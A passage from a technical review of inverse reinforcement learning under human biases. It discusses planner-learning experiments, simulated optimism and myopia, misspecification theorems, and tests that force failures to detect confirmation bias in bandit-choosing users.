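For an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovers 98.1 per cent of the reward, about 10 points more than either learning algorithm. (The main text gives 86.2 for Algorithm 2, but the appendix lists that figure for a variant that trains the planner and the rewards in turn.) For the five biased demonstrators without noise, the exact planner averages 95.3 per cent, compared with 86.5 for Algorithm 1 and 86.6 for Algorithm 2. Assuming optimality with the same network gives 86.4, so learning the bias added almost nothing. Using the network instead of the exact planner lowered the average by about 9 points.

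Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning is much larger than the benefit of learning the bias. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noise, the exact planner averages 48.1, far below both learning algorithms. Its scores closely follow those of the network that assumes optimality, which suggests that it also allows for too little random error. An exact planner with the right amount of noise would be a fairer comparison, but the paper does not include one.

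Part of the network's error comes from its short planning horizon. Opposite corners of the grid are 26 moves apart even without walls, and the network looks ahead only 10 times. Shah recalls that, to find out why the network was learning badly, he worked out by hand which weights would make it plan optimally and found that the original design could not represent them. Adding a layer to process the rewards improved the results.

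### Good predictions from a useless reward

The researchers also trained the planner and the rewards together without starting from an optimal planner. Planning with the inferred rewards earned 2.6 per cent of the maximum reward, and a variant that trained the two in turn earned −3.9 per cent. Shah explains that positive and negative rewards were about equally common, so a planner pursuing an arbitrary reward would earn about zero.

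Yet the first of these versions was the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls but kept the rewards in place, it predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions, compared with 63.6 per cent for Algorithm 2 and 25.7 per cent for the exact planner. Random guessing among the five actions would get 20 per cent right. Choosing a method by its predictions would therefore have meant picking a useless reward over the one that recovered 98.1 per cent.

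This is strong evidence that the impossibility result matters in practice. Even with thousands of maps and some tendency toward simple planners, the network needed a further assumption to find a useful reward.

### Repeating the test without a planner

Differentiable planners have improved since 2019. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, show that the original design never solves 35-by-35 mazes when the route takes more than 60 steps. They attribute this to the network being too shallow and applying the same filter everywhere, although a square next to a wall allows different moves from one in the open. Their version has 5,000 layers and adjusts the filter to each square, and it solves nearly all 100-by-100 mazes. They did not use it to infer rewards. They also say the old filter was adequate for small mazes and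 short routes, so we can't tell how much the new version would have helped on a 14-by-14 grid.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reran the grid experiment without the planner. They trained an image-processing network to predict each square's reward from a demonstrator's policy, using 5,000 maps with known rewards and another 2,000 to check its progress. Over 30 trials, the network came close to the maximum for all twelve demonstrators and did at least as well as Algorithm 1 on each.

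The behaviour evidently contained enough information to recover a good reward on these maps, so much of the loss in 2019 was due to the method. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that Algorithm 1 lost some of this information by first approximating the planner and then searching backwards through the approximation.

The approach also works on behaviour that is far from optimal. In one test, a simulated robot arm was supposed to reach a goal but instead circled the goal's mirror image. Policies trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.93, where 1 means being at the goal, and policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.96. Without known rewards, an observer might conclude that the arm's goal was the place it circled. Known rewards make it possible to learn how the arm's movements relate to its goals, however strange the relation, as long as different goals lead to different movements.

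If two goals lead to the same behaviour, more data cannot show which one a person has. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their method converges to the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each one is given the behaviour. Those probabilities depend on how common each reward was in training. If half of the people who eat donuts at lunch in the training data want donuts and half want salad, the method assigns the next donut eater a reward midway between the two.

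The method can also need a lot of data. On a harder task, where the arm must pick up an object and carry it to a goal, the score was 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, but 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states each. Some of the inferred rewards were wrong in states that the labels did not cover, and the arm learned to exploit the errors.

### Assuming part of the planner

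Other researchers assume the general form of the planner and learn only its limits. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) assume that an agent searches through possible plans, and they infer both how far it searches and its reward. They simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their model recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44 per cent of the agents' actions, compared with 20 per cent for a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards, so the bias was easier to recover than the reward even with the right kind of planner.

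The inferred limits of human chess players also correlated with their skill. This is better evidence about how people plan than about whether the method can discover what they want, because both players want to win.

Mistaken beliefs are another possible source of bias. Filan objects that many human errors come from misunderstanding the world, whereas the grid experiment gives the planner an accurate map. Shah replies that the network can learn distorted chances of moving from square to square, but concedes that this is different from a person misjudging a particular situation. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Wei, Zeng and colleagues estimate the reward together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment works. They state in advance how accurate they expect those beliefs to be, so the strength of this near-optimality assumption is explicit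 rather than set by the length of training. *More Than Irrational* (2025) models errors that come from imperfect memory. It assumes that the true dynamics of the environment are known, and describes its account of memory as probably too simple for realistic agents.

Assuming that people are near-optimal has also helped to predict their behaviour. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, found that models of people need far less human data if they start from optimal behaviour. Laidlaw and Dragan start instead from a range of plausible policies and narrow it down as a person repeats the same mistakes. Their model predicts people as accurately as models trained to imitate them, using much less data. But both papers test prediction and cooperation, not reward inference.

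### Where known rewards would come from

Even with better networks, these methods must assume that behaviour relates to rewards in the same way in training and in use. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption very strong, because people may have different habits and rules of thumb for different kinds of task. Schwarzer and colleagues' method requires it too. A network trained on how someone plays a grid game might learn nothing about why they put off writing a paper.

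Researchers also have to supply the known rewards. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth exactly twice as much as one, however much the person values the prize. Researchers would then know the reward without asking how much the person values money. However, this works only in tasks where the tickets are the main thing at stake, and a person may be much more careful, or much less tempted, in such a task than when choosing lunch.

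## Simulated people with a known or wrongly assumed bias

Shah and colleagues' network gained little from learning a bias, partly because it planned poorly. Their experiment did not show how much an observer would gain from knowing the bias exactly. Chan and colleagues studied this with simulated people in problems small enough for exact calculation. They also measured what happens when an observer mistakes a bias for random error.

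### How to build a bias

A flawless planner solves the Bellman equation. With the chance P of reaching each next state s′ written out, it is

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [ r + γV(s′) ]

where r is the reward for the step. Chan and colleagues create each bias by changing one part of this equation and having the simulated person plan with the result. The table shows four of the changes, with invented examples.

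| Bias | Change to the equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Multiply each chance P by exp(ω(r + γV(s′))), then rescale the chances to add up to 1 | With ω = 1, an even chance of getting 0 or 2 looks like an 88 per cent chance of getting 2 |
| Illusion of control | Raise each P to the power n, then rescale | With n = 2, a move that works 80 per cent of the time seems to work 94 per cent of the time |
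| Loss aversion | Replace a gain r with ln(1 + r), and a loss of size r with −c × ln(1 + r) | With c = 2, a gain of 3 counts as 1.39 and a loss of 3 as −2.77 |
| Myopia | Lower γ, or stop the calculation after h steps | With h = 3, a reward on the fourth step counts for nothing |

The constants set the strength of each bias, and some can also reverse it. A negative ω makes the person a pessimist, and an n below 1 makes them underestimate their control over events. Chan and colleagues also simulate Boltzmann noise, hyperbolic discounting, and people who care about the best moment of an experience instead of its total.

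### When the observer knows the bias

The main experiment uses 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Every action leads to one of two next states, with random probabilities. Only three states carry a reward, and each reward can take four values, which makes 64 possible combinations. The observer knows exactly how the person plans, watches 3, 15 or 30 steps, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination.

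The score is the log loss, −ln of the probability the observer gives the true reward, so lower is better. An observer who has seen nothing gives each candidate a probability of 1/64 and scores ln 64 = 4.16, while one who gives the true reward a probability of one half scores 0.69.

Chan and colleagues found that, with 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a flawless person. They had expected flawless people to be the easiest to learn from. Optimism with ω = 3.16 was the most informative, followed by the illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10. Setting n = 0.1 actually produces the opposite of an illusion of control, because a move that works 80 per cent of the time seems to work only 53 per cent of the time.

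Loss aversion may be the exception because a loss-averse person in this model behaves exactly like a flawless planner with a different reward. The bias changes the reward values but not how the person's behaviour depends on them.

The comparison uses the most informative strength of each bias. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made the reward harder to infer. The result therefore shows that a bias can help an observer infer the reward, but leaves open whether real people's biases have strengths that help.

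### Why a short-sighted driver is easier to read

Chan and colleagues explain the result using mutual information, which measures how much an observer's uncertainty about the reward falls once it knows the policy:

I(reward; policy) = H(reward) − H(reward | policy)

H is the entropy, or average uncertainty. If the observer knows how the person plans, the second term equals the average log loss after seeing the whole policy. When the behaviour is the same under every candidate reward, the mutual information is zero, even if the behaviour is sensible.

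In their driving simulation, a driver wants to move into the right-hand lane, where two slower cars are travelling, while keeping up a target speed. The observer has to work out which of four weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between the two cars whatever the weight. Drivers who plan only three or five steps ahead also merge if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they try to overtake the front car by going off the road. Going off the road is worse driving, but it gives the observer information about the driver's reward.

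| | Plans 3 steps ahead | Plans 5 steps ahead | Plans 7 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.690 | 0.824 | 1.383 |
| Information gained | 0.696 | 0.562 | 0.004 |
| Similarity of the estimated reward to the true one | 0.999 | 0.940 | 0.350 |
| Return from the estimated reward | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.856 |

With four equally likely weights, the observer scores ln 4 = 1.386 before seeing any choices, so it learned almost nothing from watching the seven-step driver. It gained about ln 2 = 0.693 from the three-step driver, as much as it would from narrowing four candidates down to two.

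The last two rows come from a second method, which searches for the single best-fitting reward. Its figures are less convincing, because Chan and colleagues started the search at the true reward to stop it from getting stuck. The 0.999 shows that the search stayed close to the true reward, but not that it could have found it from another starting point. The driving scores in the final row, where 1 is the best possible, also vary much less than the similarity scores. Even a reward that barely resembled the true one produced fairly good driving on this road.

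The same thing happens on a simulated frozen lake of 5 by 5 squares, with holes that carry a penalty of 10 and two rewards worth between 0 and 4. If the far reward is worth 4, a flawless planner heads for it whether the near one is worth 0 or 1. Someone who plans five steps ahead goes to the near reward if it is worth anything, so an observer can tell from their path whether it is worth 0 or 1.

Random error can be informative in the same way. Suppose a donut is worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the alternative is nothing. A flawless eater always takes the donut, which doesn't help the observer choose among the four values. A Boltzmann eater with β = 1 takes it 73, 88, 95 or 98 per cent of the time, so the observer can infer the value from the frequency. Chan and colleagues prove that this works for any number of candidate values, although distinguishing 95 per cent from 98 per cent would take many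 observations. The observer also needs to know β, because doubling β changes the percentages exactly as doubling the donut's value would.

The donut is the right choice under all four values, but the extra information becomes useful when circumstances change. For example, a 40 per cent chance of the donut with a 60 per cent chance of losing 1 is a good bet if the donut is worth 2 (0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2) and a bad one if it is worth 1 (0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2).

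Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They did not try this with real people, who might find it hard to be short-sighted in exactly the way the robot assumes.

### When the observer mistakes the bias for noise

Next, Chan and colleagues had the observer assume Boltzmann noise with β = 10, whatever the person's actual bias was. This hurt reward inference far more than any of the biases had when the observer knew about them. In some cases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior.

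An invented example shows how evidence can leave an observer worse off. A person lives next to a donut shop, where a donut is worth 1. A cafe further away is worth either 0 or 4, with equal probability. The person is too short-sighted to consider the cafe and goes to the donut shop three days in a row. They would have done this whatever the cafe was worth, so the observer should still consider both values equally likely, which gives a log loss of 0.69.

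An observer who assumes Boltzmann noise with β = 1 calculates that the person would choose the donut shop 73 per cent of the time if the cafe were worth 0, but only 5 per cent if it were worth 4. After seeing three visits to the donut shop, the observer assigns a probability of 0.0003 to the cafe being worth 4. If the cafe is worth 4, the log loss is 8.2. Averaged over the two possible values, the loss is 4.1, about six times that of an observer who ignored the visits.

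The observer can avoid much of this damage with a roughly correct model of the bias. When Chan and colleagues had it assume the correct type of bias but the wrong strength, in many cases it still did much better than when it assumed noise. It also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, for example a low discount factor for a person who stopped planning after a fixed number of steps. But the observer needs a precise model of the bias to learn more from a biased person than from a flawless one.

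These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to model people's biases, but they come from problems with very few candidate rewards. They don't guarantee that a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward in general.

### Mistakes about more than planning

An observer can also be wrong about what a person knows or can do. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who walks to a cafe that has already closed. An algorithm that assumes the person knew it was closed would infer that they wanted a walk. It might also infer that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords likes resetting them. And if it wrongly assumed that a person could take some action, it might conclude that they were avoiding it on purpose.

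Better predictions won't necessarily reveal such mistakes. In the example of the person who works through 99 boring days towards a goal, a model with the right goal but small errors about how the work leads to it could easily predict less accurately than one in which the person enjoys boredom. An algorithm that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong reward. The error would show up later, if a shortcut to the goal appeared and the person took it.

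Steinhardt and Evans find a precedent in language modelling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but for a long time the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a sequence. Modelling the tree structure correctly helped only in rare cases, so it hardly affected the average score.

### A bound on the error

Hong and colleagues measure the error in the model of the person by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(true probability / assumed probability) over the person's choices. Under their smoothness condition, the bound on the error in the reward is

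expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the probabilities of choices respond to changes in the reward.

Suppose a donut is really worth 0.41 more than a salad. The Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts that the person takes the donut 6 times in 10, but temptation raises this to 7 in 10. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.022. An observer who ignores temptation infers a value gap of ln(7/3) = 0.85, which is 0.44 too high. If the observer knows the gap lies between −2 and 2, c is about 0.07, and the theorem limits the error to 0.77. If the gap could be anywhere between −5 and 5, c falls to 0.004 and the limit rises to 3.2.

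The limit rises because someone with a very strong preference chooses the same thing almost every time, so strengthening the preference further hardly changes their choices. A small error in the model can then correspond to a large difference in the reward. Chan and colleagues also found behaviour least informative in this situation.

Hong and colleagues also apply the theorem to short-sightedness, and show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. But the multiplier can be so large that this bound is not useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, a true discount factor of 0.9 and an assumed one of 0.99, the divergence could be as high as 900 under their formula.

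Hong and colleagues' experiments went better than this bound would suggest. In small grids, and in a video game about landing a spacecraft, the inferred reward got steadily more accurate as the assumed behaviour approached the actual behaviour. One test used recordings of 10 people, who tended to crash because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a policy to imitate these people, then gave the observer a series of models that ranged from near-perfect play to the imitation. The error in the inferred reward shrank as the models got closer to the imitation.

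This is some of the little evidence from real human mistakes, but the test was easy because the observer had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the landing pad. The best model in the series was also the policy that had generated the behaviour, so its error was bound to be small.

### When a tiny error reverses the reward

An inferred reward can also be wrong in size without doing harm. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask when an observer with the wrong model of the person still infers a reward that leads to the right policy. They prove that if the observer assumes the person is flawless, no departure from that assumption is safe. But an observer who assumes Boltzmann noise will recommend the right policy for any person who takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often.

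Temptation breaks this condition when it makes someone take the worse option most often, as with a donut eater who really wants the salad.

Skalse and Abate also consider a stricter standard, under which the inferred reward has to rank all policies correctly. The only error the Boltzmann model can then contain is a wrong value of β, which merely rescales the reward. A model with the wrong discount factor fails both standards. At the time, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking.

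In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. A distance of about 0.5 means that the rankings are roughly unrelated. They prove that in any environment where actions have consequences, any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can produce a distance of at least 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one.

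The argument relies on rewards that almost cancel out. Suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at the gym, which brings one reward on arrival and another a step later. An observer can tell from the person's choices that stopping is worth 1 in total. If the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.89, rewards of 179 on arrival and −200 a step later could explain this, since 179 − 0.89 × 200 = 1. If the true factor is 0.9, the same rewards make the stop worth 179 − 0.9 × 200 = −1. A helper who planned with these rewards and the true factor would keep the person away from the gym. A smaller error in the discount factor would require larger rewards to produce the same reversal.

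A similar problem arises if the observer is wrong about where actions lead. On a slippery floor, someone who steps right might move straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each of these moves has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving straight and 2 for either diagonal. On a floor with good grip, the person always moves straight, so stepping right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

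#### How much these cases matter

An observer would have to be unlucky, or have a strange prior, to explain a visit to the gym with rewards of 179 and −200. Skalse and Abate define robustness by the worst case, so a single bad pair of rewards violates it. Chan and colleagues exclude such pairs by allowing only 64 rewards, and Hong and colleagues by limiting the size of rewards and assuming that only one reward fits the data best. This probably explains much of the difference between the discouraging theorems and the encouraging experiments.

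Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the candidate rewards could help. In the extreme case where only one step carries a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward. Exercise, for example, has a negative reward now and a positive one later, so an observer who ruled out all rewards that partly cancel would misunderstand most people who exercise.

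The researchers also disagree about what counts as a large error. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward is safe against small errors in the observed policy. For example, someone who prefers donuts to salad by 0.01 chooses donuts 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses donuts 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight error could lead an observer to confuse the two. Skalse and Abate count this as the largest possible mistake because the two rankings are opposite, while Hong and colleagues would count it as an error of 0.02.

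For a helper serving lunch, the smaller figure seems the better guide, because the wrong meal leaves the person only 0.01 worse off. The gym example is more worrying because the helper would act against the person's clear preference.

### Keeping every reward that fits

An observer who can't specify the bias exactly could give a range of rewards instead of a single answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this with its declared limits on how far each demonstrator falls short. A reward stays in the set if

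best possible total − demonstrator's total ≤ declared limit

for every demonstrator. These conditions are linear in the reward, so a standard optimisation method can handle them, and nobody has to say what kind of mistakes the demonstrators make.

The donut eater who takes a donut 7 times in 10 for now and 3 times in 10 for next week can be treated as two demonstrators. Suppose salad is really better by 0.85. The choices for now then lose an average of 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.60 per meal, and the choices for next week lose 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.26. With these two losses as the limits, the set contains every reward from donuts being better by 0.37 to salad being better by 0.86. This range includes the true reward but doesn't show which food the person prefers. A declared limit of 0.3 for the choices for now would have excluded the true reward.

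Indifference is always in the set too, because no policy loses anything if all outcomes are worth the same. The paper's method picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be bad, such as acting at random. This does not help with the donut eater, whose two sets of choices average out to exactly what a coin toss would produce.

The method works better when demonstrators make different mistakes. In one experiment, demonstrators cross a 20-by-20 grid that contains 20 portals, and each knows how to use only one portal. Under the inferred reward, the truly best policy fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with all 20. With a standard method that assumes roughly Boltzmann behaviour, the shortfall fell only slightly, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the average of 20 poor performances.

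The researchers then trained a small language model on five simulated demonstrators, each of whom could use only one of five arithmetic tools. With the feasible-set method, the model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent with the standard method.

In both experiments, each portal or tool was known to at least one demonstrator. But people tend to share biases such as temptation, so adding more people who give in at the same donut shop would do little to narrow the set. The paper suggests tuning unknown limits by starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on separate data, but an observer has no such data for a person's true preferences.

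## Telling a biased user from an unbiased one by intervening

In the experiments by Chan and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues, the observer could only watch. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that can also interfere with what happens to the person, called the user. The user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed at different, unknown rates. The observer sees the choices but not the outcomes, because a real system often can't see them. It doesn't ask the user about the outcomes either, because it might then adopt the user's bias.

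Suppose a commuter can take either of two buses. Bus A is on time on 50 per cent of days and bus B on 80 per cent, but the commuter can learn this only by riding them. Statisticians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines with different payouts. A commuter who always takes the bus that has done best so far may never discover that the other is better, but one who keeps switching takes the worse bus more often than necessary.

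### Thompson sampling and two biases

Biechy and colleagues assume that the user handles this trade-off by Thompson sampling. The commuter's belief about each bus is a Beta(a, b) distribution over its possible success rates, with a mean of a/(a + b). It starts at Beta(1, 1), which makes all rates equally likely. Each success adds 1 to a and each failure adds 1 to b, so three successes and one failure give Beta(4, 2), with a mean of 0.67. Every morning the commuter draws a random rate from each bus's distribution and takes the bus with the higher draw. A bus with few rides has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw and the commuter takes it again. As the rides add up, the better bus has the higher draw almost every time.

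The user reasons correctly from what they record, but a bias can distort the record in one of two ways:

- Under a fixed distortion, a success registers as a success with probability u, and a failure passes as a success with probability v, whatever the user believes.
- Under confirmation bias, successes always register, but a failure is more likely to pass as a success if the user thinks highly of the option.

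For confirmation bias, the simulations use the formula

P(failure passes as success) = the larger of γm and 1 − C(1 − m)^p

where m is the success rate the user expects, and γ, C and p set the strength of the bias. With γ = 0.5, C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects an option to succeed half the time misses 75 per cent of its failures. One who expects it to succeed 90 per cent of the time misses 99 per cent.

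### Why watching cannot reveal a fixed distortion

Suppose the commuter has a fixed distortion and registers a success 90 per cent of the time but mistakes a failure for a success 30 per cent of the time.

| | True success rate | Successes that register | Failures that pass as successes | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus A | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.60 |
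| Bus B | 0.80 | 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.78 |

Now imagine an unbiased commuter in another town, where the buses really are on time on 60 and 78 per cent of days. On the first morning, each commuter takes bus A with probability 0.5. If they do, each records a success with probability 0.6, which moves the belief about A to Beta(2, 1), and a failure with probability 0.4, which moves it to Beta(1, 2). They take A again with probability 2/3 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. For both commuters, the probability of taking bus A on the first two mornings is therefore

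0.5 × (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 0.267

The same argument applies every morning, because equal records produce equal beliefs, which produce equal chances of each choice. Biechy and colleagues prove by induction that the two users produce any sequence of choices, of any length, with the same probability. An observer who starts by thinking that bias is 50 per cent likely will still think so after a thousand mornings. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows any planner, including absurd ones, but here both explanations are plausible and the observer even knows how the user learns.

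In simulations, Biechy and colleagues trained two standard classifiers to tell such users apart, using up to 800 choices. The classifiers were right 50.0 per cent of the time, give or take 0.3 percentage points, and so was the best possible decision rule. The theorem already guarantees this result, so the simulations mainly check the code. An observer that also saw the outcomes could tell the users apart.

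The ambiguity doesn't always matter to an observer who wants to help. A fixed distortion multiplies the gap between two options by u − v, which here shrinks the gap between the buses from 0.30 to 0.18. Bus B is still better, so recommending it is right in either town. The size of the gap would matter if bus B cost more. If the extra fare were worth 0.2 of an on-time arrival, B would be the better choice only in the first town.

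If v is larger than u, the order reverses. In one simulated setting, u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, and the commuter would record success rates of 0.55 for bus A and 0.40 for bus B. They would settle on A, the worse bus, and an observer could not distinguish them from someone for whom A really was better.

The model also assumes that success is objective. We can check with a clock whether a bus was late, but someone who registers a dull film as a good one has arguably enjoyed it. For matters of taste, treating either the recorded rate or the "true" one as the person's reward again requires a normative assumption.

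### How confirmation bias traps a user

Confirmation bias gets stronger as the user becomes more confident, so it can do lasting damage. In one simulation, four options succeed 50, 80, 60 and 30 per cent of the time. Users initially expect the first to succeed 67 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. By round 1,000, the biased users had 17 times as much regret as unbiased users with the same starting beliefs. The first option is the third best, but 1,824 of the 4,000 biased users got stuck on it.

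With C = 1 and p = 2, a user who expects a rate of 2/3 has a 1 in 9 chance of registering a failure when one happens. Each recorded success raises the expected rate, to 3/4, then 4/5 and so on, and the chance of registering a failure falls to 1/16, then 1/25. The first option fails half the time, so the chance of ever registering a failure is at most

0.5 × (1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + ...) ≈ 0.20

even if the user sticks with the option forever. The chance of trying something else also falls, quickly enough that some users never do. Biechy and colleagues prove that any inferior option can trap a user in this way, provided that b is above 1 in the user's starting beliefs about all the other options. Here those beliefs are Beta(1, 3). The figure of 17 therefore comes from users who start out optimistic about a mediocre option and pessimistic about everything else.

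### Forcing an option to fail

To test for confirmation bias, the observer picks an option that the user thinks highly of, makes the user choose it several times in a row, and makes it fail each time. The observer then lets the user choose freely, and concludes that the user is biased if they pick the same option again.

In the main test, the user's belief about this option starts at Beta(5, 1), which has a mean of 0.83, and the two alternatives have means of 0.33 and 0.38. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's belief is Beta(5, 17), with a mean of 0.23, while the belief of a biased user who registered every failure as a success is Beta(21, 1), with a mean of 0.95. Sixteen rounds were enough for the observer to be right 95 per cent of the time.

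A gentler version leaves the choices to the user and makes the option fail only when they pick it. This version took 27 rounds to reach the same accuracy. Unbiased users had 9.6 forced failures on average instead of 16.1, because they soon stopped picking the option. The proof for the harsher version guarantees success only after 260 rounds, because it assumes the worst case for each of several possible errors separately.

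With the setting used, C = 0.01 and p = 2, the biased user in this test mistakes at least 99 per cent of failures for successes, whatever the user believes. The guarantee itself covers only extreme cases, because for this level of accuracy it requires the user to have at most a 1 in 60 chance of registering even one failure, however long the block lasts.

The simulations also tested C = 4, which the guarantee does not cover. The harsher test reached the target in 24 rounds, but the gentler one did not reach it within 600. The gentler test can therefore fail to detect a user who initially misses 89 per cent of failures, the rate the formula gives for p = 2, C = 4 and a starting belief of 0.83.

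The observer also has to know how firmly the user holds their starting belief. An unbiased commuter who has taken many rides might start with a belief of Beta(50, 10). The mean is again 0.83, but after 16 failures it falls only to 50/76 = 0.66. This commuter would usually take the same bus again, and the observer would wrongly call them biased.

### What remains open

Biechy and colleagues list which of their results hold for which bias:

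| | Fixed distortion | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|
| Watching only | The observer cannot detect it | Open |
| Forcing failures | Useless if every real failure registers (v = 0); otherwise open | The observer can detect it if it is strong enough |

If v = 0, both kinds of user record a forced failure as a failure, so forced failures cannot tell them apart. The commuter with v = 0.3 would record some forced failures as successes, which an unbiased commuter never would. Forced failures would therefore give the observer some evidence, but nobody has calculated how many the observer would need. So Biechy and colleagues do not prove, for any single bias, both that watching must fail and that a known number of interventions will succeed.

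They do not propose using the test on real users. Sixteen failures in a row would frustrate people and could make them lose trust or leave. Biechy and colleagues say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Annoyance would also affect people's choices, making the result harder to interpret, and detecting a bias does not by itself correct it. The test also harms unbiased users because they learn from it. The unbiased user in the main test ends up expecting a good option to succeed only 23 per cent of the time.

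Biechy and colleagues recommend low-stakes studies with consenting participants, using counter-evidence the participants can verify. For the commuter, this could be the bus company's punctuality records. They also suggest studying many users who share an environment, so that the observer could learn the true success rates from the group and test only the unclear cases. This would require some limit on how environments differ, since otherwise a population of biased users could look like an unbiased population in a different environment.

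### A language model as observer and as user

In an appendix, Biechy and colleagues repeat some of the tests with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. When it saw only users' choices, it classified users with fixed distortions correctly between 48.8 and 50.7 per cent of the time, no better than chance. When it also saw a log of forced failures, its accuracy in detecting confirmation bias levelled off at 68 per cent with the harsher test and 55 per cent with the gentler one.

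The model's confidence scores were more informative than its verdicts. Given one biased and one unbiased user, it scored the biased user higher 92 per cent of the time at best. It could rank users, but it set the threshold for calling a user biased in the wrong place. A rule that only checks whether the user returns to the failed option is more accurate than the model's verdicts, reaching 95 per cent after 16 rounds.

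Biechy and colleagues also had the model play the user. They gave it a track record for an option, showed it a failure and asked it to report the outcome. It reported up to 35 per cent of failures as successes, most often when the expected success rate was 0.83, and it never misreported a success. These results fit their definition of confirmation bias poorly, although they see close agreement. With the fitted values (γ = 0.15, C = 36, p = 1.17), their formula gives only 12 per cent at 0.83 and at most 14 per cent anywhere in the range they tested. Even 35 per cent is far below the rates at which forced failures reliably reveal that a user is biased.

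### Confirmation bias or habit in real people

*Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) gives evidence from two experiments that people learn in a biased way. In each experiment, twenty people chose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards. The researchers modelled the value of an option as moving towards each new outcome by a fraction called the learning rate. People who saw only the outcomes of their own choices had a higher learning rate for good surprises than for bad ones. People who also saw the other option's outcome learned more about that option when it did badly. In both cases, people gave more weight to outcomes that confirmed their choice.

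The forced-failure test can miss a milder bias. Suppose someone's learning rate is 0.4 for good surprises and 0.1 for bad ones. If an option pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, its estimated value settles around 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, well above its true average of 0.5. But 16 failures in a row multiply this estimate by 0.9^16 = 0.19, bringing it down to 0.15. The person would move to another option, and the observer would conclude that they were unbiased. Biechy and colleagues find the same problem in their simulations. When the bias is weaker, forced failures lower the user's expectations until biased and unbiased users behave alike.

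People may also repeat choices out of habit, whatever the outcomes. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, ran a similar task online with 143 people per condition. They found a confirmation bias when they fitted a model without habit, but the bias disappeared when they added a tendency to repeat recent choices. *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning* (2023) reanalyses nine experiments with 363 people and finds that allowing for habit shrinks the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

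Researchers can mistake habit for a learning bias even when they fit a model that includes both. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran (2025) simulated people who had habits but no learning bias, using parameters fitted to the participants in ten experiments. When they fitted the combined model to the simulated choices, they found a confirmation bias in nearly every experiment. This happened partly because the usual fitting method starts from the assumption that habits are weak, and partly because the experiments had too few trials to correct that assumption. The researchers then checked whether the bias in the real data was larger than habit alone would produce. Some earlier findings failed this check, but the bias remained significant across the ten experiments combined.

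Forced failures would not separate habit from confirmation bias either. Making someone choose the same option 16 times could itself create a habit, which the observer would mistake for a refusal to learn.

### Watching someone who is still learning

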